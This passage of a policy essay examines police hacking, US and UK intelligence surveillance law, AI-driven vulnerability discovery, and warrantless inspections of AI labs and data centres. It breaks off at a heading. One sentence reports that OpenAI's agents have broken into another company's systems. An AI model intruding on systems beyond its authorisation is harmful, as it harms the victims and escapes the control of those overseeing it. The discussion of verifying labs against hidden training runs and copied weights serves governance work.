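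That comparison is too harsh, because most of the findings were unconfirmed. By October, Anthropic's staff had checked only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidates by hand. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, also notes that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products. A better comparison comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), which reports 629 confirmed repairs among 5,087 vulnerabilities in Anthropic's disclosure programme, or about 12%. Some of the rest may not be real problems (the maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports), but many probably are.

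The optimistic view for officials is that agencies have no reason to hoard flaws that are easy to find. An agency can report one flaw and look for another. It may even be able to keep using the first, since many reported flaws stay unpatched for months. This would make the rule that Bellovin and colleagues wanted easier to follow.

But criminals and foreign spies can use similar tools, so a flaw that police keep secret may not stay secret for long. In RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), which predates current AI models, Ablon and Bogart studied more than 200 privately held exploits and estimated that outsiders publicly disclosed about 5.7% of the underlying flaws each year. At that rate, a flaw has a 16% chance of becoming public within three years. If, for illustration, AI quadrupled the yearly rate, the chance would be 54%. Neither figure includes flaws that outsiders find but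 don't disclose.

Rediscovery may be speeding up. The number of findings marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 on 8 September to 1,670 on 2 November. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws first. But Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, so part of the rise could be bookkeeping, and a duplicate doesn't show when the other person found the flaw.

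The argument that cost will limit police hacking is also weaker if flaws are cheap to find. If a model could find a way into a phone for a few thousand dollars, a small police force might hack phones in cases where it would never have considered doing so before, and judges would have to do more to limit the practice.

Faster discovery of flaws is already leading private researchers to set shorter disclosure deadlines. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, will cut the time it waits before publishing details to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026). Anthropic plans a 30-day period for serious flaws from January 2027. These deadlines press software makers to fix flaws quickly, but they could leave users exposed if a volunteer maintainer has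 hundreds of reports to get through.

The US government has a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to coordinate work on flaws found by AI. Experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought its promises overblown, but said it could help organisations decide what to repair first. Michael Daniel, who was President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, describes a coming AI-driven flood in *After the Flood* (2026) and argues that the government must also change how it decides whether to keep flaws secret. AI seems to strengthen the case for prompt reporting, because a secret flaw is now easier to replace and more dangerous to keep. But the benefit will be small if nobody has time to fix the flaws officials report.

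### The warning about encryption

On 2 December the NSA told operators of US national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. It said AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems "currently in use". Sabin (2026) notes in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the agency did not name the companies or the algorithms.

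Two days earlier, Anthropic had announced that unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical attack on two of the new post-quantum standards. The NSA's warning concerned a different discovery. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that this discovery was new and valid and affected other algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). American agencies said the advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

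The episode resembles the choice between disclosing and exploiting a software flaw, but the stakes are higher. Governments now know about a weakness whose details aren't public. The NSA could exploit such a weakness but has chosen to urge people to upgrade, which counts against the view that spy agencies always keep weaknesses for their own use. Replacing encryption takes years, though, and the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Any model weights in an AI lab's stolen traffic might be obsolete by then, but research discussions and passwords could still be useful.

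### Why AI labs are a special case

Stealing a lab's model weights can do more harm than reading its email, because the thief can run the model, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the lab can't recall the copy. Even a small increase in the chance of theft could therefore outweigh the value of the evidence in an ordinary criminal case.

Police hacking could make AI labs less secure in several ways. If officials keep quiet about a flaw in software that controls access to a compute cluster, every lab that uses the software stays exposed. Investigators' software might also leave a connection that someone else can take over. And an agency that stores its hacking tools badly may lose control of them, as the NSA did with EternalBlue.

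A permanent route for official access would be worse, because a thief could use it too. A route built to send officials large files at 10 gigabits per second could transfer the weights of a trillion-weight model in 27 minutes, which leaves a security team little time to notice. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. An official route exempt from such limits would let a thief avoid them, and staff might mistake the theft for a lawful transfer.

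AI labs have many security weaknesses that are unrelated to police hacking. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and introduced restricted clusters for sensitive models. One more flaw that police keep secret may not add much risk at a lab with thousands of others. But as labs use AI to fix the flaws that are easiest to exploit, the few that remain will become more valuable to both investigators and thieves. Officials therefore have good reason to immediately report any flaw that exposes model weights, even if they lose a way into a suspect's computer.

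## What may intelligence agencies do that police may not?

Police generally need to suspect a crime before a judge will let them search a lab or tap its phones. Intelligence agencies can collect information without suspecting a crime if their purpose is to understand foreign governments or guard against foreign threats. They could watch an AI project because of who controls it or what its models might soon be able to do.

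In American law, the limits on intelligence surveillance depend mostly on the target's nationality and location. A "US person" is a citizen, a permanent resident or, with a few exceptions, a company incorporated in the United States. OpenAI is a US person, and so is a Chinese engineer there who has a green card. An engineer at a lab in Shanghai usually isn't, and has much less protection.

| Target | Main US power | Who approves it | What officials need |
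|---|---|---|---|
| Someone in the United States, such as a lab's engineer | Individual surveillance order | A judge of the surveillance court | Probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent |
| A foreigner abroad who uses an American email or cloud company | Section 702 | The court approves general rules each year, and analysts pick the targets | A reasonable belief that the target is foreign and abroad, and a foreign intelligence purpose |
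| A foreign lab, when the collection happens abroad | Executive Order 12333 | The executive branch alone | A foreign intelligence purpose |

### An order against an American lab or its staff

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) set up a special court to review government requests to spy inside the United States. The Chief Justice picks its eleven judges from the ordinary federal courts. They meet in secret and normally hear only the government's side.

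Under the U.S. Code's *Issuance of order*, the judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and that a foreign power or its agent is using, or is about to use, each account or place officials want to monitor. The government doesn't have to show that anyone has committed a crime.

A "foreign power" can be a government, a terrorist group or a company that a foreign government directs and controls. A foreigner can count as an agent just by working for a foreign power. The definition is narrower for Americans. It mostly covers people who knowingly act for a foreign power, such as by secretly gathering intelligence, in ways that break or may break criminal law.

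An American lab that trains a dangerous model carelessly therefore can't be targeted, because recklessness doesn't make it a foreign power's agent. A foreign investor's minority stake wouldn't be enough either. The court also can't treat Americans as agents solely because of activities that the First Amendment protects, such as publishing research. The obvious target would be an engineer who was secretly passing model weights to a foreign intelligence service. An order for that engineer's chat account shouldn't give officials the whole company's messages.

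A surveillance order against Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer in the conference-room case, would have required evidence that he was working for a foreign government, whether or not there was a recorder. No such order in the case is publicly known.

An order against a US person lasts up to 90 days, and one against a foreign power or a foreign agent lasts up to a year. In an emergency, the Attorney General can start surveillance before applying to the court, but must apply within seven days. If the court refuses, the government can't use what it collected as evidence. The court can also order a "landlord" or "custodian" to help, so the owner of a data centre might have to let technicians into a server room and keep it secret.

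A senior official must certify that foreign intelligence is a significant purpose of the surveillance and that normal investigative methods wouldn't obtain it. Since 2001, foreign intelligence hasn't had to be the main purpose, so the FBI can use an order while also building a criminal case. Prosecutors can use the results at trial if they notify the defendant.

In spying investigations, the FBI can also send a national security letter without a judge's approval. With this letter, the FBI can obtain a customer's name, address, length of service and phone billing records, but not the content of messages.

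### How Section 702 works

Section 702 of FISA, which Congress passed in 2008, covers foreigners abroad whose messages pass through American companies. It would cover, for example, an engineer at a Shanghai lab who is of interest to the NSA and has an account with an American email provider.

1. Once a year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the surveillance court certifications. These describe the kinds of foreign intelligence they want and the rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching the data. The court reviews the rules but not a list of names.
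2. An NSA analyst chooses the engineer's address, after concluding that the user is a foreigner outside the United States and is likely to communicate information of a kind in the certifications. The engineer need not be a spy or work for a government.
3. The government sends a directive to the email company, which must hand over the account's messages. It can also make a network operator pick out messages to or from the address as they cross its cables. Companies can challenge a directive in the surveillance court.
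4. The NSA stores the messages and shares some of them with the FBI, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center.
5. Analysts search the stored messages, sometimes for the name or address of an American who wrote to a target.

The agencies may not target a foreigner as a pretext for reading an American's messages. But the programme has nearly 350,000 targets, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2026), and many of them write to Americans. An email about a conference from a researcher in San Francisco to the Shanghai engineer could end up in the database. Since 2024, FBI staff have needed approval from a supervisor or lawyer to search it for an American's messages, and with narrow exceptions they can't search solely to find evidence of a crime. They don't need a judge's approval, and the FBI has broken its search rules before.

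### Do AI data centres have to help?

In 2022 the surveillance court ruled that a company, reportedly a data centre for cloud computing, was not the kind of provider that Section 702 covered. An appeals court agreed the next year. Congress responded in 2024 by extending Section 702 to any other "service provider" with access to equipment that people use, or may use, to send or store communications. It exempted places such as homes, hotels and restaurants.

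Critics pointed out that the new wording could cover many businesses that merely have access to a router. The Cato Institute notes that the critics included some former Justice Department officials. Senator Mark Warner promised a fix, but Congress left it out of the defence bill at the end of 2024. The Justice Department said it would use the wider definition only for the type of company in the court case, but a later administration could drop that policy.

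A data centre that rents AI chips to customers almost certainly fits the new wording, and may be the type of business that prompted it. Whether a lab's own training cluster fits is less certain. The lab could argue that it isn't providing a service to anybody and that its machines hold model weights rather than communications, but this would be harder to maintain if the same machines also ran a public chatbot. No ruling on an AI data centre is publicly known, though the court's rulings are often secret.

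The change required more kinds of companies to help the agencies without expanding whom the agencies can target. A directive might require a data centre in Texas to hand over a Chinese customer's data stored there. It couldn't lawfully be used to get OpenAI's training logs, because OpenAI is a US person.

### An expired law that is still in use

Section 702 expired on 13 June 2026, after months of failed votes. In April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 to 191, but the Senate rejected it, according to Fox News' *Congress extends controversial spy law for 45 days*. The House then approved a 45-day extension by 261 to 111, according to Michigan Public (2026), and the Senate agreed.

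During those 45 days President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily, and Democratic support collapsed. On 5 June seven Republicans joined Democrats to block an extension in the Senate (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). Six days later the House rejected a three-week extension by 198 to 218, according to The Washington Times (2026).

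The agencies are still collecting under Section 702. Existing court orders allow this until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (CBS News, 2026) noted disagreement about what a lapse would mean. The position is clearest for companies that already had directives, because the law's transitional rules keep those directives in force. A data centre that received its first directive today would have a better argument for refusing.

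The extra time also took the pressure off Congress, and a month after the lapse, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found lawmakers in no rush. Senator Mike Rounds has since described a plan to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, according to Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026). Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wants a renewal this year, and expects "a very different 702" if the decision waits for the new Congress, in which Democrats will control both houses. A coalition of advocacy groups has asked Congress to keep a renewal out of must-pass bills, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* (2026).

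The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the defence bill whose text is dated 8 December, has a division on intelligence where a renewal would fit, but it isn't yet clear whether negotiators have included one. There has been no known vote on renewal since June. If Congress does nothing by 17 March, the agencies will have to rely on individual orders inside the United States and on collection abroad.

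### Should searches for Americans need a warrant?

Most of the argument is about officials searching the database for an American's messages. Senator Ron Wyden and other reformers want them to get a warrant first. The government didn't need probable cause to collect those messages because the target was a foreigner, and reformers say that shouldn't allow it to read an American's messages without going to a judge.

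A federal trial judge in New York largely accepted this argument in *United States v. Hasbajrami*, in a decision made public in January 2025. The judge held that such searches generally require a warrant, but let prosecutors use the evidence because officials had acted in good faith. In 2024, a warrant requirement had failed in the House on a 212 to 212 vote.

Reformers also don't trust the agencies to police themselves. Representative Jamie Raskin objected to April's three-year renewal because its reforms relied on the administration to report its own failings, according to NOTUS. In March 2026 a surveillance court judge found serious problems with the tools that agencies use to filter searches. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reports that the government was due to publish that opinion by 13 September and still had not done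 so eleven days later. Congress has been debating the searches while the public cannot read the court's latest criticism of them.

Supporters of renewal say that Section 702 is too important to lose, especially against terrorism. They also say that the government already holds the messages lawfully, and that a warrant would often be slow or impossible to get. For example, if the NSA saw Chinese hackers discussing an unnamed American AI lab, the FBI might want to search the messages for several labs' names to find out which one to warn. It would have no probable cause for a warrant, because the lab is the victim.

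This is a good objection to a strict warrant rule, but the 2024 proposal had exceptions for emergencies, known signs of cyberattacks and people who consent. A lab that had just learned of a possible theft would probably consent quickly. The harder case is an engineer who appears in a foreign spy's messages and might be a recruit or a target. Officials couldn't ask the engineer for consent without revealing the inquiry, and might not yet have enough evidence for a warrant. A warrant rule would hinder that inquiry, though officials could still investigate in other ways.

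### A foreign AI project abroad

If the NSA taps a cable in Asia or hacks a server in Shanghai, it doesn't need help from an American company and usually doesn't need a court order. It does this work under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981. The order assigns duties to each intelligence agency and requires rules, approved by the Attorney General, for handling information about Americans. The intelligence committees in Congress oversee these activities.

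In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment doesn't protect a foreigner with no significant connection to the United States from a search abroad. American agents and Mexican police had searched a Mexican man's homes in Mexico without an American warrant.

The agencies could therefore hack a foreign lab's training cluster, copy its checkpoints and recruit its staff without seeking a judge's approval. American law would permit this, but the lab's own country would probably treat it as a crime. The agencies would face the same technical problems as police, such as networks with no internet connection and the risk of damaging a training run.

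President Biden's Executive Order 14086 (2022) added a requirement that electronic spying be necessary and proportionate to an approved purpose, whatever the target's nationality. It is not known to have been repealed. A president can change the order without Congress, and foreigners have few ways to find out whether the agencies follow it.

An American who works at the foreign lab has more protection. A 2008 law required a surveillance court order to target an American abroad, but it was in the same part of FISA as Section 702 and appears to have expired with it. Executive Order 12333 separately requires the Attorney General to find probable cause that the American is an agent of a foreign power.

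### British bulk powers

Surveillance under Section 702 starts with an address, whereas British bulk interception allows GCHQ, the electronic spying agency, to collect the traffic on a whole internet cable and search it afterwards.

Only the heads of the intelligence agencies can apply for a bulk warrant. The Secretary of State must consider the warrant necessary for national security and proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner must approve the decision. Its main purpose must be to get communications that people outside the British Isles send or receive. A warrant lasts six months. Computers discard most of the traffic and search the rest, and analysts may examine the results only for purposes the warrant lists. To read the messages of someone known to be in Britain, they need a further warrant for that person.

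Bulk equipment interference has similar rules, but the agencies hack devices instead of tapping cables. It could help when GCHQ knows roughly where a foreign AI project is but not which machines belong to it. The agency might enter many computers on a foreign network, collect technical details from each, then look more closely at a few. In 2018 the government told Parliament that GCHQ would need this power more often than ministers had expected when the Investigatory Powers Act passed.

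The European Court of Human Rights set the main limits on bulk interception in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021). Campaign groups and journalists brought the case after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed the scale of British and American collection. The court allowed bulk interception, accepting that states may need it to find threats they don't yet know about, and did not require reasonable suspicion against each person.

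They did require safeguards from start to finish. An independent body must approve the operation at the outset, when officials define its aim and scope. Officials must assess necessity and proportionality at each stage, since the intrusion grows as they move from collecting messages to searching and reading them. An independent authority must supervise the work, and people must be able to ask for a review afterwards.

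Britain's old system failed in three ways:

- A minister approved the warrants, with no independent check.
- Applications didn't describe the categories of search terms that analysts would use.
- Analysts could search for a named person's address without prior internal approval.

The court also found too little protection for journalists' sources. The 2016 Act had already dealt with the first failing by adding Judicial Commissioners. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. United Kingdom* (2023), the court held that people living outside Britain can complain if Britain intercepts their messages on its own territory. An engineer at a Chinese lab could in theory bring a case against Britain in Strasbourg over a cable tapped in Cornwall, but would have no comparable claim against the NSA.

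### Buying data

Agencies can also buy information. Phone apps and advertising companies sell location records to data brokers, who sell them to anyone, including the government. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought phone locations and didn't think it needed a warrant. The NSA later acknowledged buying records of internet traffic, including some traffic between computers inside the United States. The records show which machines exchanged data, but not the content.

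For an AI project, such data could show which researchers had started visiting an unmarked building, or that two companies' servers had begun exchanging far more data.

The government argues that *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court's ruling on phone-mast records, limits what officials can compel a company to hand over, whereas a broker sells willingly and a hedge fund could buy the same file. Critics reply that the phone's owner never knowingly agreed to sell anything to a spy agency, and that the records reveal just as much when they are bought. *Chatrie* supports the critics, since the Court gave little weight to a user's decision to switch on a location feature. But Google supplied that data under a warrant, and no court is known to have extended the ruling to a purchase. In 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to require a court order for many such purchases, but the Senate didn't take up the bill.

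American police also buy this data, so buying it isn't a power unique to the intelligence agencies, but the agencies can combine it with what they collect secretly. In Britain the agencies need a warrant, approved by a Judicial Commissioner, to keep a large set of personal data, even if they bought it. A 2024 law relaxed the rules for data in which people have little or no expectation of privacy.

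### When a machine does the reading

Until recently, a shortage of analysts protected most people in these databases. Suppose an agency collects 10 million messages a day, each about 100 words long. At 30 seconds per message, reading them all would take more than 10,000 analysts working eight-hour days. A small language model that costs 20 cents per million words could read them for $200 a day. It could also translate them and pick out every mention of a training run.

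AI can also connect records that reveal little individually. A chip designer's phone location, flight booking and changed email habits might together suggest that the designer had quietly joined a military project. The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Carpenter* depended partly on how much a collection of small facts can reveal, and such collections are now far easier to analyse. But if a model wrongly links two people with the same name, an agency could put an innocent researcher under surveillance, and its analysts may find it hard to see why the model made the link.

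Existing safeguards mostly apply when officials search for somebody or read a message. FISA defines a query as the use of "terms" to retrieve communications. An official who types in an American researcher's name is clearly making a query about that person. If the official instead asks a model to list everyone who seems unhappy at their lab, the answer may include the same researcher even though no one entered a name. Applying the rules for searching Americans' data to both requests would make sense because the intrusion is much the same, but it is unsettled whether current law does so.

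The *Big Brother Watch* judgment has a similar weakness, because it treated the early, automated stages of bulk interception as less intrusive than an analyst's examination. That was reasonable when computers only matched addresses and keywords, but a model that summarises every message has in effect examined all of them before an analyst opens one.

### Watching for danger or stealing secrets

Governments have an interest in knowing whether a foreign lab is close to building a model that could design a pathogen or disable a power grid. The evidence would include the lab's model weights, training methods and test results, which are also its trade secrets.

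Executive Order 14086 lets American intelligence agencies collect foreign companies' trade secrets to protect national security, but not to give American companies a commercial advantage. In 2015 the United States and China each promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking to help their own companies. British law allows bulk interception for the country's economic well-being only where national security is also at stake. None of these rules prohibits agencies from collecting a foreign AI lab's files for national security purposes.

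Critics have long doubted that the distinction between collecting economic intelligence for the government and stealing secrets for companies means much. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA had spied on Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company. James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, said the United States collected economic information to warn its leaders of financial crises and to understand other countries' policies, and did not steal secrets for American firms. No public evidence shows that Petrobras's secrets reached a competitor, but Brazil's government had no way to check, so Clapper's answer did little to reassure it.

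Spying for national security is harder to separate from spying for commercial advantage in AI, because the companies that compete with foreign labs also supply the American government with models and expertise. If the NSA copied a Chinese lab's weights, it might need an American lab's help to test them. Engineers who learned a better training method from that work couldn't easily forget it. The agency could test the model on its own machines and tell outsiders only what the model can do, but no public rule is known to require this.

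## Can inspectors enter an AI lab or data centre when no crime is suspected?

A fire officer can check a data centre's sprinklers without suspecting a crime. Fire inspections don't cover the AI models, so an inspector who wanted to examine a training run would need a statute that allowed it. In the United States, the inspection would also have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which protects business premises as well as homes.

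### When an inspector needs a warrant

On 11 September 1975 a federal safety inspector arrived at Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. The firm had come up in the agency's selection process, and nobody had complained about it. The firm's president, Bill Barlow, asked to see a warrant. The inspector didn't have one, so Barlow refused entry to the working areas.

The case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), and Barlow won by five votes to three. Congress had allowed safety inspections without a warrant at workplaces across the country, and the majority thought this left inspectors almost free to choose whom to search and when.

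The warrant the majority required is fairly easy to get. Inspectors can show a judge specific evidence of a violation, or they can show that they picked the business under a general plan with neutral criteria, such as the number of workers in an industry and how often the agency wants to visit each area. An AI regulator might choose labs by the amount of computing they use and visit each one on a fixed cycle.

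The government objected that an owner who turned an inspector away could hide violations before the inspector came back with a warrant. The majority replied that a judge could issue the warrant without telling the owner, so the second visit would still be a surprise.

Some industries get less protection from warrantless inspections. Joseph Burger took cars apart in a Brooklyn junkyard. In November 1982, police officers came to inspect it under a state law that didn't require a warrant. Burger had neither a licence nor the required record of vehicles and parts. The officers checked serial numbers against a police computer and found stolen cars.

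In the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987), six of the nine justices upheld the inspection. They reasoned that people who enter a "closely regulated" industry know that officials will inspect them, and so can expect less privacy. Even in such an industry, an inspection without a warrant must meet three conditions:

1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
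2. Inspecting without a warrant is necessary to make the regulation work.
3. The statute does the job of a warrant, by telling owners to expect inspections for specific purposes and by limiting their time, place and scope.

The justices did not object that police had carried out the inspection, or that it had produced evidence for a prosecution. An AI inspector who came across signs of fraud could therefore probably pass them to prosecutors. Critics worry that police who lack probable cause might send an inspector instead.

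The U.S. Supreme Court took a narrower view in *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail for six months. The justices struck this requirement down by five votes to four because owners had no chance to object to a neutral decision-maker before facing a penalty. The city could easily have provided that chance by having officers fill in a simple subpoena form. If there was reason to fear that the owner would alter the register, an officer could guard it until a hearing.

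Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the majority, also noted that the Court had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor, firearms, mining and car junkyards. She said hotels did not belong with them because they are not "intrinsically dangerous". Justice Antonin Scalia, in dissent, thought it reasonable for police to look through a guest register because criminals often use cheap motels.

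Lower courts have been more willing to allow warrantless inspections. The Institute for Justice's *warrantless inspections of businesses*, a critical account by a campaigning law firm, lists barbershops, funeral homes and banks among the industries that judges have classed as closely regulated. The Ninth Circuit's *Phillip Killgore v. City of South El Monte* (2021) added massage businesses, six years after *Patel*. But when a Kansas kennel owner challenged inspections, the Tenth Circuit (2024) sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether the business was closely regulated.

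### Would frontier AI count as closely regulated?

No court is known to have decided whether developing frontier AI (the most capable models) is a closely regulated industry. According to the Animal Legal & Historical Center, the factors in the Kansas case included the history of warrantless inspections, how extensive the rules were and whether other places had similar rules. Judges also consider how dangerous the industry is.

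The government's best argument for warrantless inspections is that AI is dangerous. OpenAI's agents have already broken into another company's systems, and a stolen model could help many more people do the same. The lack of a long history of regulation need not defeat this argument. *Burger* repeats a passage from an earlier mining case, where the Court said it would be absurd if a new industry with enormous potential hazards, such as nuclear power, could never face warrantless inspections just because its regulation was recent.

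A lab would argue that it is more like a hotel than a mine. Most people use AI models for harmless work, and *Patel* says that almost any business can serve criminal ends. The lab would also argue that few rules apply specifically to American AI developers, so its founders did not accept inspections by entering the business. Congress could pass more rules, but relying on them to justify inspections would be somewhat circular, because the government could then reduce any business's constitutional protection by regulating it heavily.

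Under present law the lab would probably win this part of the argument, but the government would probably win it after some years of detailed licensing for the largest training runs. The government would then have to meet *Burger*'s three conditions.

Preventing large cyberattacks or the theft of model weights should easily qualify as a substantial interest. The lab's best response would be that this interest doesn't justify everything an inspector might ask for. A concern about cyberattacks may justify checking who can copy the weights, but not reading salary records or customers' chats.

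**Necessity.** The lab has the better argument here. The government would argue that inspections must be a surprise because an administrator can delete a log or swap one model for another in seconds, while a mine owner can't rebuild a tunnel before an inspector gets a warrant. But *Patel* rejected a similar argument about hotel registers, since officers can get a warrant without warning the owner. Judges could easily handle the applications, because only a small number of companies train frontier models, whereas Los Angeles had about 2,000 hotels.

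Whether an inspection law can substitute for a warrant depends mostly on how well Congress writes it. A law that named the sites it covered, the number of visits and the records inspectors could see would have a good chance of qualifying. The mining law that the Court upheld required at least four inspections a year at underground mines. A power to demand "any information relevant to safety" would cover nearly everything an AI lab has and let the inspector choose the target.

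### Monitoring that never stops

A regulator might prefer a constant feed of data to occasional visits. Maine requires lobster boats with federal permits to carry trackers that report their position whenever they are in the water, and in November 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the rule under *Burger*. The judges described the searches as "non-discretionary across the industry" and "minimally intrusive" (Noyes, *Court sides with government regulators over tracking commercial lobster boats*, 2025). The Supreme Court declined to take the case on 5 October 2026 (ABC News, *Supreme Court declines to hear case of a lobster fisherman*, 2026).

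That helps the case for a meter that reports how many chips in a data centre are busy. The Cato Institute's *Thompson v. Wilson* warns that any agency could now copy the approach. But the ruling is a weaker precedent than it looks. The Maine Department of Marine Resources' *Brief in Opposition* (2026) says the lobstermen had conceded that their industry was closely regulated, which is the point an AI lab would fight hardest. The Supreme Court's refusal to hear a case also doesn't mean it agrees with the result.

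A dispute in New York is closer to the AI industry's concerns. The city requires ride-hailing companies to hand over the drop-off details of every trip. A federal trial judge upheld the rule in 2026, holding that the industry was pervasively regulated and that companies could challenge the rule in state court. Wheely, one of the companies, appealed. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Wheely, argues that a chance to object means little when the city demands all the records indefinitely, because there is no particular request for a judge to review.

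The trip records also concern passengers, who have no say in the disclosure. *Curing Administrative Search Decay* (Hans, 2018) had already noted how much data about individuals was moving from companies such as Uber and Airbnb to governments in the name of regulation. This objection would apply most strongly to an AI regulator's standing demand for users' conversations, and much less to a demand for the number of chips in use, which reveals almost nothing about any individual.

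### How chemical and nuclear inspectors get in

Congress has already had to reconcile the Fourth Amendment with inspections of private industry by foreigners. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, obliges countries to open relevant chemical plants to inspectors from an international body in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The American statute that implements it dates from 1998 and works as follows:

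1. Officials ask the plant's owner for consent, which the owner may refuse for any reason.
2. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials ask a judge for an administrative warrant of the kind that *Barlow's* requires. They explain why the plant is subject to inspection, but don't have to suspect wrongdoing.
3. If another country has accused the United States of cheating at a particular site, and the owner refuses entry, officials need a criminal search warrant based on probable cause.

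An accusation makes entry harder because it singles out one site, possibly based on secret intelligence that the accuser won't share, whereas a routine inspection follows a general plan. The president can also refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. No country is known to have requested an inspection based on an accusation, called a "challenge inspection", anywhere, so nobody has tested the criminal-warrant rule.

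An American AI regulator wouldn't have to copy that rule. Under *Barlow's*, inspectors can get an administrative warrant if they have specific evidence of a violation, so an employee's tip about an unreported training run could be enough. Writing this warrant procedure into the law would cause the regulator little delay and would avoid most of the argument about *Burger*.

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for "managed access", which lets the host limit what inspectors see to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. During a challenge inspection, staff may cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers. They can also ask inspectors to choose a few buildings at random instead of visiting them all, and can limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals.

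The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has a similar arrangement. Under the Additional Protocol, which many countries have signed to give inspectors wider access, the IAEA normally gives 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site its inspectors are already visiting. A country can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, but the restrictions must still let inspectors reach a credible conclusion. At some uranium enrichment plants, inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls at short notice along agreed routes and check that nobody has rearranged the pipes to make weapons-grade material, without needing to learn how the centrifuges work.

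### What would carry over to a data centre?

| Method | In a chemical or nuclear plant | In a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Counting equipment | Inspectors compare tanks or centrifuges with what the country declared | Works well, because chips have serial numbers and thousands of them are hard to move overnight |
| Seals and cameras | They show whether anyone has opened a container or moved material | They protect the hardware, but staff can still change the software over the network |
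| Samples | Traces of uranium can remain for years | A properly deleted file may leave no trace |
| Hiding unrelated secrets | Staff log off the computers | The computers are what inspectors came to see |
| Limited results | A test shows only whether a listed chemical is present | Inspectors could see a model's test scores and not its weights, but no treaty lists which scores are dangerous |

The biggest difference from chemical weapons inspections is how quickly material can leave the site. In a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, as many as 108 hours can pass between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their entry to the site. The treaty partly addresses this delay by requiring the host to record vehicles that leave. Those records wouldn't reveal that someone had sent model weights over a network, which can take less than half an hour. Copying also leaves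 the original in place, so finding the weights where they should be doesn't show that no one has copied them.

An AI inspection would therefore need evidence that the lab couldn't alter unnoticed after learning that inspectors were coming. The lab could send the regulator a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint and log on the day it made them. Months later, an inspector could pick a file, recalculate its fingerprint and check it against the original. The regulator couldn't work out what was in the file from its fingerprint. It also couldn't use the fingerprints to detect a training run that the lab had never reported.

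*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a proposal to detect unreported runs by sending mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be running something the company hasn't declared. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing. Belfield would add physical inspections to check for tampering. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, also relies on random or routine audits of large data centres.

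Monitoring built into chips has a serious drawback. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it, at the very least, "a government-mandated security vulnerability", and at worst a way for the government to watch all computing on those chips. Computer scientists object to built-in wiretaps for much the same reason. The objection has little force against an inspector who reads serial numbers in person.

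Random sampling also limits how much an inspector sees. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 racks and the company has secretly altered 50 of them. Inspectors who open 60 racks at random have about a 96% chance of finding at least one altered rack. If the company has altered only one, the chance is 6%. Sampling is therefore good for detecting a large hidden training run, which needs many machines, but poor for finding one stolen copy of the weights, which fits on a drive.

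The company shouldn't choose which racks are inspected or know the choice in advance. Inspectors could watch the lab's staff type the commands, using the lab's own screens and cables, because plugging in the inspectors' equipment might introduce malicious software or give them a way to carry files out. They would then have to verify that what the screens showed was accurate.

### Trade secrets and the duty to pay

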